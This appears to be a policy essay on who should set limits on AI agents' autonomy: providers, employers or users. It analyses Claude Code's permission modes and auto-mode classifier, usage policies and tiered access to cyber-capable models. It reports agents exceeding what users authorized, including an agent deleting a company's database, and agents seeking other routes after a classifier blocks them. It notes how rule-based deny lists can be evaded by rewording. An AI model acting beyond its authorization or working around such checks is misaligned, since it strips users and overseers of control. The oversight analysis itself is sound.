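Narayanan and Kapoor expect safety concerns to slow the use of AI in high-stakes work. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), a reply from the AI Futures Project, which expects much faster progress than they do, objects that they look at the most cautious institutions when the most aggressive users set the pace. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, largely bypassing their hospitals' own procedures. This supports the leakage argument because it suggests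 that people will get around an institution's caution when a tool is useful and easy to obtain.

The AI Futures Project accepts that outside defenses are useful while AI remains controllable, but expects them to fail against a hostile superintelligence, much as a good password won't stop a determined intelligence agency. Because that objection concerns AI systems that turn on people, it does little to weaken the case for better backups to protect against a careless user's agent.

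Amodei thinks wide access is at least as likely to favor attackers as defenders, and he wants each capable model to undergo mandatory safety tests before release to determine which side it would help more. He was responding to an open letter defending open-weight models. Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and dozens of other companies had signed it, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Unlike his position on the proposed ban, this one fits Anthropic's commercial interests, since the company competes with open-weight models.

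In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Kapoor and Narayanan concede more than they did a year earlier. They write that AI might upset the balance between attackers and defenders for a time, leaving schools, hospitals and power grids at real risk, and that restricting the most advanced systems might help in the short run. But they think restrictions can gain a few months at most. They note that automated tools for finding software flaws have long been free to everyone, including attackers, and became central to defense. They also admit that resilience needs action from many more organizations than restriction does, and that the US government has a poor record of coordinating such work.

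Caps and resilience can support each other. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) recommend adaptation as a complement to controls on how AI spreads, which they expect to become less feasible as developers multiply. For harms that accumulate, a cap reduces the number of accidents, and backups or better security limit the damage from the rest. Where a single act could cause the harm, defenses have to be ready before the first user who switches providers acts, so even a cap that users are certain to evade eventually could be worth having for the months it gives defenders to prepare.

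## The case against letting a few firms decide

Leakage limits how many users an autonomy cap reaches. Other objections concern the firms that would set the cap, and those objections would apply even if no user left.

### Firms that profit from agents

The model of the unilateralist's curse assumes unbiased errors, but a provider earns money when customers use its agents, so it may err towards allowing too much autonomy. Besanson (2026) reports in *The Inference Bottleneck* that Claude Code's annualised revenue had reached $2.5 billion by February 2026. An agent that works through the night uses more of what Anthropic sells than one that waits until morning for approval. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *‘I’m deeply uncomfortable’* that Amodei has admitted the company is under "an incredible amount of commercial pressure".

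Suppose every firm overestimates the value of a grant by the same amount b, plus a random error with standard deviation σ. Each firm then makes a harmful grant with probability 1 − F((−V* − b)/σ), where F is now the standard normal distribution. The table applies this formula to the earlier example, where V* = −3 and users' errors have a standard deviation of 1.

| Shared bias b | Chance that at least one of five firms makes the grant, σ = 1 | The same chance with errors half as large, σ = 0.5 |
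| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.7% | Almost zero |
| 1 | 11% | 0.02% |
| 1.5 | 29% | 0.7% |
| 2 | 58% | 11% |

A bias of 1.5 therefore raises the risk from 0.7% to about 29%. A majority vote among the five would cut it to about 0.3%, but voting cannot remove a shared bias. With a bias of 3, the vote would be wrong half the time. Bostrom and colleagues expect voting to reduce systematic bias only if the voters' biases are at least partly independent.

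Even a 29% risk is far below the near certainty that at least one of a million independent users grants the extra autonomy, and users have selfish reasons for optimism too. But the users' risk is much lower if they tend to make the same mistakes. It is only about 6% when they share nine-tenths of the variance in their errors, and a bias of roughly 0.75 among the firms is then enough to cancel the advantage of having fewer deciders. Having fewer deciders has no such advantage when the harms are separate, and a bias of 1.5 raises the expected number of users who wrongly get the extra autonomy from 1,350 in a million to about 67,000.

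The best reply is that firms may know more than users. In the table's last column, firms with a bias of 1.5 but errors half as large do exactly as well as unbiased firms with full-sized errors. Firms also have a commercial reason for caution, since an agent that destroys a customer's data damages the firm's reputation. The case for centralizing depends on whether firms' information is good enough to outweigh their bias, which is an empirical question.

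### One mistake reaches every customer

Now suppose the five firms are unbiased, have errors as large as a user's, and each decide for 200,000 of the million users. Each firm has about a 1 in 740 chance of making the wrong grant at V* = −3. The expected number of users affected is 5 × 200,000 × 0.00135, or 1,350, the same as when users decide for themselves.

However, the firms would make mistakes less often, but in much larger numbers. Independent users would almost always make between about 1,280 and 1,420 wrong grants. The five firms would usually make none, but about once in 150 such decisions they would together make at least 200,000. If the firms copied one another, mistakes would be even rarer, and each would affect all one million users.

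If one wrong grant is enough to do all the damage, it is safer for wrong grants to come in rare clusters. If harms add up, clustering makes no difference on average. But if harm grows faster than the number of accidents, clusters are worse. Suppose every wrong grant led to an accident, and data-recovery services could cope with 10,000 accidents at once. Users deciding independently would never overwhelm those services, but the firms would about once in 150 decisions.

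A provider can at least correct a central mistake for everyone at once. In June 2026, Anthropic released a model, Fable 5, that silently switched users to a weaker model when their requests looked like attempts to train a competing system on its answers. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) reports that researchers objected, and that Anthropic apologized and made the switch visible two days later. Nobody could find and correct 1,350 scattered settings that quickly. If a wrongly granted permission caused accidents at a steady rate over a year, withdrawing it after two days would prevent more than 99% of them.

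### The most permissive provider

Users who can choose among providers can get a given level of autonomy if just one provider allows it, so the curse still applies among firms, as it does among nations that each follow their own laws. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) raises the same concern about developing superintelligence, where the least cautious developer may determine the outcome.

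Firms also react to one another, which the model leaves out. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, which describes its policy on severe risks, OpenAI reserves the right to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic similarly worries in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It therefore declines to commit on its own to everything it recommends for the industry.

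Both policies concern catastrophic risks, but competition over permission modes could work the same way. If four firms always matched the most permissive one, a mistake by any of the five would affect all one million users, and the expected number of wrong grants at V* = −3 would rise from 1,350 to about 6,700.

Matching a rival is sometimes reasonable, because a second release adds little harm when the first is enough to cause all of it. OpenAI says that before adjusting to match a rival, it would confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. When harm grows with each release, every firm that follows adds victims, so a strict version of that last check would usually rule out following.

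Letting a few firms decide is a problem even when those firms mean well. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a "Savior's Trap", in which each developer believes its rivals are less careful and hurries to reach advanced AI before them. Because all of them can believe this at once, they share a bias towards going ahead.

However, five firms can use remedies that a million strangers cannot. They know roughly how many deciders there are, so each could demand a larger apparent benefit before acting. If each requires an apparent benefit of at least 1, the ideal threshold for four deciders, the chance that any of the five makes the harmful grant at V* = −1 falls from 58% to 11%. At least one would still make a beneficial grant worth +1 about 97% of the time.

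A firm that raises its threshold alone may lose business to the others. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models a related choice, how fast competing laboratories develop AI. With more laboratories competing, each requires a larger reduction in danger before it will accept another month of delay. If one laboratory slows to the speed that would be best for all, its rivals slow only part of the way. A voluntary pledge on speed therefore achieves little unless it binds every laboratory.

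Anthropic would prefer third parties to judge the safety arguments of all relevant frontier developers. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that the small number of firms makes frontier development "relatively legible to the law". GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic has also committed to keep at least its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons, whatever its competitors do.

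A common rule would replace five providers' judgments with one. That would end the curse among them, but any error in the rule would reach every customer. The rule could also entrench the firms it binds. Allyn (2026), in *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, reports critics' concern that a slowdown among the largest companies would consolidate their power just as others are trying to catch up.

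### Limits that users did not choose

People may reasonably object to a limit they had no part in setting, even if it is sensible. In a television interview in November 2025, Amodei said he was "deeply uncomfortable" with a few companies and a few people making decisions about AI's future. Asked who had elected him and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, he replied, "No one. Honestly, no one."

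In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, the computer scientist Andy Konwinski (2026) argues that the trouble with Fable 5's hidden safeguard was that Anthropic "assumed the decision was theirs to make", more than that it decided badly. He accepts that advanced AI could enable cyberattacks and biological weapons. He proposes a research commons, funded by public and philanthropic money, where scientists could work on frontier AI without joining a private laboratory. This would widen the group that studies the risks, but somebody would still have to decide what the commons' own agents may do.

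Wang (2026), in *Final Authority in AI Governance*, objects that provider control gives providers "authority without consequence". Suppose an agent is about to change the configuration of a payment service. The provider sees a command, while the employer knows how much revenue depends on the service, whether it can reverse the change and whose approval its rules require. The employer will also usually bear the loss if the change goes wrong. Wang would therefore give employers the final say over particular actions. He concedes that providers often need strong authority over whether to release a model or give it dangerous tools, because they see new abilities first.

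Wang's division fits the difference between separate and shared harms, but employers do not bear every consequence. PocketOS's customers had no more say in its agent's autonomy than they would have had in a provider's cap. Bostrom and colleagues raise this problem when they ask who should vote on a risky initiative. They imagine three agents able to act, two of whom are in favor, while almost all of the millions affected are against. Counting everyone affected may be morally better. By that standard, leaving the delegation decision to users is not clearly more legitimate than leaving it to firms, and both are less legitimate than a public rule that the people at risk helped to make.

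### Who gets left out

Another complaint is that tiered access gives large, well-connected organizations the best tools first. In April 2026, Anthropic released its Mythos Preview model to selected partners so that they could repair their software. Besanson counted about twelve partners. He estimates that roughly 95% of paying customers lack access, although his figure of more than 300,000 business customers implies a share above 99.9%.

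Leicht, in *Cut Off*, expects this pattern to spread. He predicts that new models will go first to US security agencies, then to trusted defenders, and later to firms that can pass demanding identity checks. Start-ups and foreign governments may get only limited products. He blames security risks and a shortage of computing power more than bad faith. His remedies include more data centers, better defenses and deals in which US allies host data centers in return for guaranteed access. Cole (2026), in *What Is OpenAI Trusted Access for Cyber?*, warns European companies that if their best defensive tools are available only through a verification programme, their security depends on an outside provider's rules.

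Providers may also have a commercial reason to restrict access. *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* (Ramzanali and Wheeler, 2026) points out that model providers compete with start-ups that build on their models, and calls for a ban on unjust discrimination in price, speed or quality of service. In Besanson's model, a provider gains more from withholding its best model as the gap between that model and the generally available one widens, and as it excludes more customers. So the profit motive can push a firm to give ordinary customers too much autonomy and potential rivals too little access. Besanson found no public evidence, as of April 2026, that Anthropic was favoring Claude Code over competing products built on its models.

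In November 2025, Anthropic publicized an AI-driven cyberattack. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, responded with a harsher accusation, that people who wanted "regulatory capture" were using such warnings to get open-source models regulated out of existence. But a restriction that profits a firm can still address a real danger. Besanson allows that a closed release can benefit society when the withheld ability threatens outsiders.

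*The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) models one way such a benefit could arise, with a laboratory choosing when attackers and defenders get a new model. If both get it together, neither gains an advantage, but early access for defenders gives them a lead that makes attacks less frequent. The estimates of AI capability behind this result came from a panel of language models, so they are weak evidence of how large that lead would be. The Stimson Center, which opposes long-term restrictions, accepts that a temporary one may have been right for Mythos.

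Clear admission rules could reduce some of the unfairness. In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), OpenAI says it is neither practical nor appropriate "to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", and promises objective criteria, such as identity checks, for defenders large and small. These criteria limit favoritism, but OpenAI still writes them. Narrower restrictions would also help. Toh and Jain warn against using worries about frontier systems to justify locking down systems that pose little risk, and they would accept anonymous use in their lowest tier.

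### When anyone can block a good idea

Bostrom and colleagues illustrate the reverse of the unilateralist's curse with a Norse myth in which the goddess of the underworld agrees to release the god Baldr if everything in the world weeps for him. One giantess refuses, so he stays dead. Vetoes in the UN Security Council can have the same effect. When each of N parties can block an initiative, it goes ahead only if all of them estimate its value as positive. The probability of that is F(V*)^N. With five independent parties, an initiative worth +1 therefore fails 58% of the time, which is also how often a harmful initiative worth −1 goes ahead when any one of the five can act alone.

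If the model, the classifier, the employer and the user could each veto an agent's action, and their judgments were independent, they would block a worthwhile action with a value of +1 about half the time. Real checks rely on some of the same information, so the true rate is probably lower.

Competition among providers weakens limits on harmful autonomy, but it also protects users from excessive caution. All five firms would refuse a grant worth +1 only about 0.01% of the time, so a user who can switch will nearly always find one that allows it. A single common rule set by one equally noisy judge would wrongly refuse the grant 16% of the time, and an agreement that gave each of the five firms a veto would refuse it 58% of the time. This favors reserving common rules for harms so severe that preventing them justifies losing some good uses.

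Bostrom and colleagues also consider whether their remedy, the principle of conformity, would suppress useful dissent. Under this principle, people should become less willing to act alone, or to block others alone, until the group is no longer biased toward action or inaction. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how hopeless the US military position in Vietnam was, although most colleagues with access presumably thought a leak would do no good. If he had deferred to an imagined vote among them, he would have stayed silent.

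They reply that people may remember the mavericks who succeeded better than those who did damage, and that a wider vote, including outsiders, might have supported Ellsberg. They add that the curse may have done some good in overly deferential societies by offsetting a bias against acting alone. The effect of a provider's cap on agents could also depend on the bias already present. In a company whose managers refuse most requests to let agents run unattended, a cap would add caution where there may already be too much, but it would correct a bias toward autonomy among developers who routinely switch off approval prompts.

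## Do defaults and permission settings govern what users delegate?

Claude Code is the best-documented case of how users treat a limit they can change. Until August 2026, it asked developers to approve most actions by default, and Anthropic has published figures on how many developers changed that setting. By default, a classifier now reviews most of those actions instead.

### From approving each action to skipping the checks

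Anthropic currently offers six permission modes.

| Mode | What runs without a person's approval | What happens to other actions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Manual | Reading project files, harmless look-up commands and anything the developer has pre-approved | The developer answers a prompt |
| acceptEdits | The same, plus file edits and common file commands, such as move and delete, inside the project folder | The developer answers a prompt |
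| plan | Commands for exploring the project, usually after the classifier has checked them | Edits wait until the developer approves a plan |
| auto | Whatever the developer's rules or the classifier allow | The classifier blocks them, and the agent looks for another way |
| dontAsk | The same as Manual | Claude Code refuses them |
| bypassPermissions | Almost everything | A few prompts and refusals remain |

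Developers can also write rules for particular commands. An allow rule lets a command run without approval, an ask rule forces a prompt, and a deny rule blocks the command in every mode. Deny rules override ask rules, which override allow rules. The rules match a command's text, not its effect, so a rule against "git push", which uploads code to a server, misses the same command written slightly differently. Anthropic therefore warns that a deny rule is not a security boundary.

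Developers can create an allow rule without opening a settings file. When the agent asks to run a project's tests, they can answer "Yes, and don't ask again", which pre-approves the test command for future sessions in that project. This delegates very little, but a rule that allows every command beginning with "python" delegates almost everything, because the agent can write a Python program to delete files or send them elsewhere.

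Claude Code makes auto mode easier to enter than bypassPermissions. A keyboard shortcut cycles a session into auto mode without a confirmation, and many prompts now include the answer "Yes, and switch to auto mode". To use bypassPermissions, a developer must enable it when starting the session and, the first time only, accept responsibility in a warning dialog. Claude Code ignores a project's own settings file if the file sets either mode, so a developer who downloads a stranger's project does not take on the stranger's choice of mode.

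### How auto mode reviews an action

In auto mode, Claude Code applies the developer's rules first. It then lets through most read-only actions and edits inside the project folder, and sends nearly everything else to the classifier. While auto mode is on, it suspends allow rules broad enough to run any code, such as the one for Python, because they would let the potentially most damaging commands bypass the classifier.

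The classifier works in two stages. A fast filter, instructed to err towards blocking, decides whether to allow each action. If it flags an action, the model reconsiders it with more careful reasoning. Anthropic tested an early version on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents. The filter alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, while the two stages together blocked 0.4%. But the full system missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user authorized. That sample is small, and Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier.

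When the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually tries another route. After three blocks in a row or twenty in total in a session, auto mode asks the developer for approval and resumes once they give it. If each harmless action had an independent 0.4% chance of being blocked, a session would need about 5,000 of them to reach twenty blocks, and three in a row would almost never happen. Repeated blocks therefore usually have a common cause. According to Anthropic, the classifier often lacks information about the company's systems, but the agent may also be trying to do something its user doesn't want. In both cases the developer gets to decide, so the fallback does not limit what they can delegate. If an agent is running from a script with nobody to ask, the blocked action does not run and the agent carries on.

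Anthropic designed auto mode's classifier never to approve some actions, mainly sending a user's code or secrets to an outside destination. A developer who wants to do this must leave auto mode or type the command themselves, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Organizations can add their own prohibitions.

For many other blocked actions, the developer can give permission in the conversation, but must name what makes the action dangerous. For instance, "you can force-push" does not authorize the agent to overwrite a project's shared history unless the developer also names the branch. Each approval normally covers one action.

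In the terminal, Claude Code asks the developer before deleting a critical folder, and refuses the deletion if nobody answers within two minutes. The classifier does not normally review such deletions, but a developer can change a setting so that the classifier decides.

### What users did while asking was the default

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) reported that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval about 20% of the time, while users who had reached 750 sessions did so over 40% of the time. The figures cover interactive sessions by people who had signed up since 19 September 2025.

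Anthropic attributes the increase to growing trust, but part of it may be a selection effect. People who complete 750 sessions within a few months are unusually heavy users and may have been more permissive from the start.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops. Experienced users seem to have replaced some advance approval with supervision during the work. Such supervision can stop an agent that is slowly going wrong, but it would rarely have helped in a case like PocketOS, where the deletion took about nine seconds.

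The median turn stayed at about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. It rose smoothly instead of jumping with each new model, which Anthropic takes as a sign that models could already handle more autonomy than users gave them. The growth in the longest unsupervised runs matters for the unilateralist's curse, which depends most on the most permissive users.

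Claude Code also limited its own autonomy by stopping to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, it did this more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. Anthropic trains its models to ask such questions, so some of the supervision that looks like the user's choice comes from the provider.

The study covers only one provider, and its sessions come from a product that people use overwhelmingly for software. It provides much less evidence about developers who build their own agents, because Anthropic cannot reliably link their API requests into sessions.

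Anthropic published a second set of figures in August, when it announced the new default.

| Measure | Result | Main limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Permission prompts that users approved | 97% | Most prompts probably concern safe commands, so approval is usually right |
| Interactive sessions that started in bypassPermissions | 25% | Heavy users count for more, because the unit is a session |
| Active command-line users who had written an allow rule for shell commands (June 2026) | 49.5% | Some rules cover only a narrow command |
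| Users who had used bypassPermissions or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command | 62% | Includes anyone who silenced prompts for one harmless command |

Anthropic interprets the 97% approval rate as a sign that many users approve commands by reflex. The rate alone cannot show this, since a careful reviewer would also approve nearly every safe command. Anthropic tested for reflexive approval separately by planting dangerous commands. But users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented. They were much more willing to refuse a plan for a whole task than one command among hundreds.

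The figures on allow rules are harder to interpret because Anthropic does not make clear whether they are shares of all active users or only of those who had written a rule. It reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% have rules, like the one for Python, that amount to the same thing. If these are shares of all active users, nearly half had in effect stopped reviewing shell commands. If they are shares of those who had written a rule, about a quarter of all active users had. Either way, many users in Manual mode were approving far less than its name suggests. The share with an allow rule was also growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

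Anthropic gives no sample sizes for these four measures, and it released them to justify a change it wanted to make. The 25% figure is still broadly consistent with the February study, although the two measure different things.

The ask-first default therefore influenced many sessions, but it was far too weak to prevent a harm that any one agent could cause. In the earlier example, a wrong grant became almost certain once one user in 200 independently changed the default. A quarter of sessions isn't necessarily a quarter of users, but it leaves little doubt that more than one in 200 Claude Code users had changed it.

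### How auto mode became the default

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced auto mode on 24 March as an optional preview for Team customers. The announcement described asking for approval before every file change and shell command as "a safe default" that made it impossible to start a large task and walk away. Anthropic made auto mode available to all users on 10 July.

Hall (2026) reported in *PSA* on 14 August that auto mode had that day become the default for new sessions on Anthropic's individual and Team subscriptions. Users who had already set a different default kept it, though some were asked once whether they wanted to switch. Auto mode stayed optional for Enterprise customers and for people who used Claude Code through the API or a cloud platform such as Amazon Bedrock. Anthropic said this would give administrators time to review the change.

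Those exemptions lasted about six weeks. According to timwei's user guide, *Claude code 新手篇 8.5： Auto mode* (2026), they ended with an update on 25 September, which Aleinikov (2026) identifies as version 2.1.283 in *Claude Code Modes Compared*. Since that version, interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor start in auto mode on every plan and cloud platform, unless the user or an administrator has chosen another mode.

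Sessions still start in Manual mode in organizations that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the US health-privacy law, and wherever the chosen model does not support auto mode. Scripted runs also start in Manual if the developer has not set a mode, a rule that Anthropic extended on 16 October to some runs that could previously start in auto mode. Nobody is there to answer prompts during a scripted run, so Claude Code refuses any action that needs approval unless the developer has arranged for it in advance.

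The change then spread beyond coding. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on Pro, Max and Team plans. Enterprise administrators would get an email before it became the default for their organizations.

Neither the August announcement nor the October update gives the share of users who kept auto mode. The closest figure is in *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), which reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default. But Anthropic published this on 7 August, a week before the default changed. The figure therefore describes people who had chosen auto mode, many of whom probably had long tasks to run, and cannot show what happened to users who were switched to it by default.

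Even good data on use after August would be hard to interpret, because Anthropic promoted auto mode in other ways at the same time. In August, it stopped charging subscribers for the classifier's extra computation. On 19 September, it made a version without that charge the default for API and Enterprise customers. Four days later, it added a recommendation to Claude Code's usage report, with an estimate of how many recent prompts auto mode could have handled.

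Providers can also change defaults that few users know exist, such as what happens when nobody answers. Alders (2026), in *Claude Code*, criticizes a version released on 1 July that let the agent carry on if a person didn't answer its request for direction within 60 seconds. By contrast, under the two-minute limit that Anthropic introduced in September for deleting critical folders, the deletion is refused if nobody answers. In both cases, the provider's default determines the outcome when the developer is away.

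### Defaults in other fields

Research on retirement saving provides some of the best evidence on defaults. Madrian and Shea (2001), in *The Power of Suggestion*, studied a large US company that began automatically enrolling new employees in its pension plan. About 49% of employees hired in the year before the change had joined, compared with about 86% of those hired in the year after, although both groups were free to join or leave. Most of the automatically enrolled savers also kept the default contribution rate and investment fund, a combination that almost nobody had chosen before.

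Defaults also affect choices outside pensions. *When and Why Defaults Influence Decisions* (Jachimowicz et al., 2019) combined 58 studies with more than 73,000 participants. On average, making an option the default increased its uptake by about 0.68 standard deviations, a fairly large effect, though it varied widely across studies. Defaults worked better when people took them as a recommendation or saw them as what they already had.

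Claude Code's ask-first default looks weak compared with the pension default. One likely reason is that an employee can ignore a pension default for years, while Manual mode interrupts a developer dozens or hundreds of times a day. Each prompt gives the developer a new reason to turn the prompts off.

Auto mode should therefore keep more of its users than Manual mode did. It rarely interrupts users, so they have few occasions to reconsider it, and Anthropic recommends it as at least as safe as manual review. This is a prediction from other fields, not a finding about Claude Code. If it is right, users are more likely to keep a default that grants autonomy than one that withholds it, because delegating takes less effort than supervising.

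Even with the pension plan's strong default, about 14% of the employees subject to automatic enrollment were not in the plan. A limit on agents that missed the same share of users would do almost nothing to prevent a harm that a single user could cause.

### Employers between the provider and the user

Employers choose the permission mode for many developers. An administrator can set a default for the whole organization, turn auto mode off or prohibit bypassPermissions. Developers cannot undo a prohibition in the organization's managed settings from within Claude Code, which makes it closer to an autonomy cap than anything Anthropic imposes on all its customers.

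This can sharply reduce the number of people who decide what to delegate. Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, made auto mode the default for all 550 employees. Its platform engineering manager, Evan Magnussen, told Vorwerck that he had also configured auto mode not to approve messages to other people, such as emails. Teams working on the company's core intellectual property adjusted the classifier to be more or less permissive for their own work, which returned some of the decision from the administrator to those teams.

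Employers also know things that Anthropic does not. Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, considered it too dangerous to let engineers skip permissions entirely, for security and legal reasons, but the engineers hated approving every command. Before auto mode existed, Nuro engineer Kai Zhou built a substitute in which a small model approved the routine 90% of actions and sent sensitive ones to a person. He now uses auto mode for all his coding, including overnight runs, but approves actions himself when the agent reviews a colleague's code on his behalf. Nuro's engineers also block the most dangerous commands outright.

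Anthropic says repeated permission prompts had been pushing engineers at Gusto, a software company for small businesses, towards bypassing the checks altogether. This leakage from strict limits to none within a single product supports the argument that a looser limit with monitoring can be safer than a strict one that people avoid. Since mid-May, about 10% of Gusto's sessions have included at least one block by the classifier.

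Anthropic chose these companies to promote auto mode, so they are probably among its most satisfied customers. They are reasonable evidence of what administrators can do, but not of what most administrators do. People who use Claude Code on a personal account have no administrator, so only they and Anthropic decide what gets delegated.

### Whom the new default moved

Anthropic's switch to auto mode affected three groups of users differently. It increased delegation among people who had never chosen a mode and had approved most commands themselves. Unless they switched back, the agent now did more without a person's consent.

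Other users had also never chosen a mode, but they had written broad allow rules. Auto mode sets those rules aside, so the classifier now checks commands that used to run without review. These users now approve even fewer actions, but their agents may be more closely supervised.

Users who had made bypassPermissions their default, or who start each session with it, kept it unless they accepted the invitation to switch. A changeable default therefore has the least effect on the people auto mode would restrain most. If only one in ten of the earlier example's million users stayed in bypassPermissions, and they judged no worse than the rest, about 135 of the 1,350 wrong grants would still be made. The true number would probably be higher, because people who overestimate the value of autonomy are more likely to be in that group.

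For the users it did move, the new default gave agents more autonomy and Anthropic more control. The company writes the classifier's standard rules, increasingly runs the reviews on its own servers, and can turn auto mode off remotely, which makes new sessions start in Manual mode. The change will make separate accidents like the PocketOS deletion less common only if the classifier is more accurate than the people it replaced. It does much less to prevent harm that a single agent could cause to everyone, because users can still choose bypassPermissions unless their employer forbids it.

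## Do usage policies and verification decide who gets the least restricted models?

A developer who puts Claude Code in bypassPermissions mode still has to follow Anthropic's usage policy. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all require human involvement in some automated decisions, mainly those that could seriously affect a particular person, but none of them requires it for everything an agent does.

### What the policies say about agents and human review

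Anthropic's *Usage Policy* took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a site that analyzes companies' terms. The policy makes users responsible for ensuring that the agents they build or deploy comply with its other rules, including when the agents use tools and browsers.

The policy is much stricter about eleven "High-risk Areas", which include medicine, credit, housing and employment. If Claude recommends rejecting a job applicant, a qualified person with the authority to change that recommendation must review it before the employer acts. The employer must also tell the applicant that AI was involved. Where the law allows, Anthropic waives the review for some decisions that are wholly in a person's favor, such as paying an insurance claim.

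Under a different rule for machinery, an agent may steer a vehicle or move a factory robot without approval for each movement, but a qualified person must be able to watch the equipment and stop it at any time. The equipment or a controller independent of the model must enforce any limits on speed or force.

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in effect since 20 November, prohibit the "automation of high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review". The sensitive areas overlap with Anthropic's and also include critical infrastructure. The rule suits agents because it covers individual steps, such as transactions and submissions, as well as decisions. In earlier guidance for one product, *Using ChatGPT agent in line with our policies* (2025), OpenAI also told users not to automate stock trading.

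Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) prohibits automated decisions made without human supervision in high-risk fields if they materially harm people's rights. It has no separate rule on agents.

These differences in wording affect whether an insurer's AI agent may pay claims overnight without anyone reviewing the payments. Anthropic's policy permits this where the law does, and Google's rule does not apply because the customers lose nothing. OpenAI's wording seems to require a review, since a payment materially affects the customer. If the agent refuses claims instead, all three companies require a person's involvement. The agent that worked on PocketOS's car-rental database would probably fall outside all three rules, even though its mistake harmed the company's customers.

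### Rules that software enforces and rules that rely on a promise

Providers can enforce some of their rules with software, such as a classifier that blocks requests for malicious code. Checking whether somebody reviewed a hiring decision is much harder, because the provider may see the request to rank the applicants but does not see what the employer does with the ranking. The rules on human review therefore depend mainly on the customer's promise to follow them.

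Providers look for violations of their usage policies. Anthropic monitors use of its products and can warn, slow down, suspend or cut off customers it suspects of breaking its policy, although a blocked request does not by itself count as a violation. According to *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, a Google help page on enforcement, Google combines automated detection with human review. It notifies customers of confirmed violations. For repeated violations, it can remove their access to its AI products or restrict their whole Google account. OpenAI can also withdraw access, and Google and OpenAI let customers appeal.

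A promise to review may restrain well-meaning users, but the most optimistic may think a quick glance counts as a review. When one agent could harm everyone, a few such users are enough to put everyone at risk, as are a few who leave to avoid a cap.

The companies can also make exceptions, and they decide who qualifies. Anthropic may agree to different restrictions with some government customers, and OpenAI may let particular partners do things that its policy otherwise prohibits. Google allows exceptions where the public benefit substantially outweighs the harm.

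### Fable and Mythos: one model with different safeguards

Anthropic relies more on software to separate its two most capable products, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. They share the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Fable is open to everyone and has safeguards that block or limit its use for hacking and advanced biology. Mythos has looser safeguards in these fields, and customers need Anthropic's approval to use it.

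Anthropic launched the first pair, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June 2026. When Fable's classifiers flagged a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered it. Anthropic deliberately made the classifiers strict, so they caught some harmless requests, but they intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

Anthropic has since narrowed the restrictions. *Made with Fable 5.1*, its September announcement of the next version, says anyone can use Fable to find software vulnerabilities, but not to write code that exploits them. Requests for exploits still go to an Opus model, as do requests for penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission to test its defenses) and questions about research and development in the life sciences.

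Outside the restricted fields, approval makes little difference to what the model can do. On one test of agents doing scientific research, Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3% and Fable 5.2 scored 74.6%. Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervened.

The partners that received Mythos in April belonged to a programme called Project Glasswing. Besanson counted about twelve, but SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) puts the first group at about 50. The June expansion, which included power, water and healthcare companies, brought the total to roughly 200 organizations.

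In October, Anthropic added Mythos to its Cyber Verification Program, which had previously loosened safeguards only on less capable models. Security teams and individual researchers can now apply for one of the three tiers described in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026). The page does not give the total number of customers Anthropic has approved.

| Tier | What applicants must show | What approval unlocks | User limit |
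| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Defense Access | Identity, the security work they do, and basic account security | Malware analysis, incident response, and checking whether a vulnerability is real | None by default |
| Red Team Access | The same, plus evidence of professional security testing, staff background checks and tighter control of devices | Authorized penetration testing and exploit development | 75 per organization |
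| Specialized Access | Authority to test critical systems, which Anthropic reviews in depth with the US government | Authorized attacks on systems such as power grids and bank-transfer networks | 25 per organization |

Individuals can apply only for Defense Access, the lowest tier, so the higher tiers exclude anyone without an organization behind them. Individual applicants need a government photo ID, and Anthropic may ask for a live selfie. It aims to decide within two days, compared with two weeks for Red Team Access, so the process is little trouble for a genuine security researcher.

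Anthropic also considers where an organization operates and whom it serves. In an October version of the programme page, Anthropic says it is more cautious about organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law-enforcement customers, because they are more likely to pass on or repurpose the model's capabilities.

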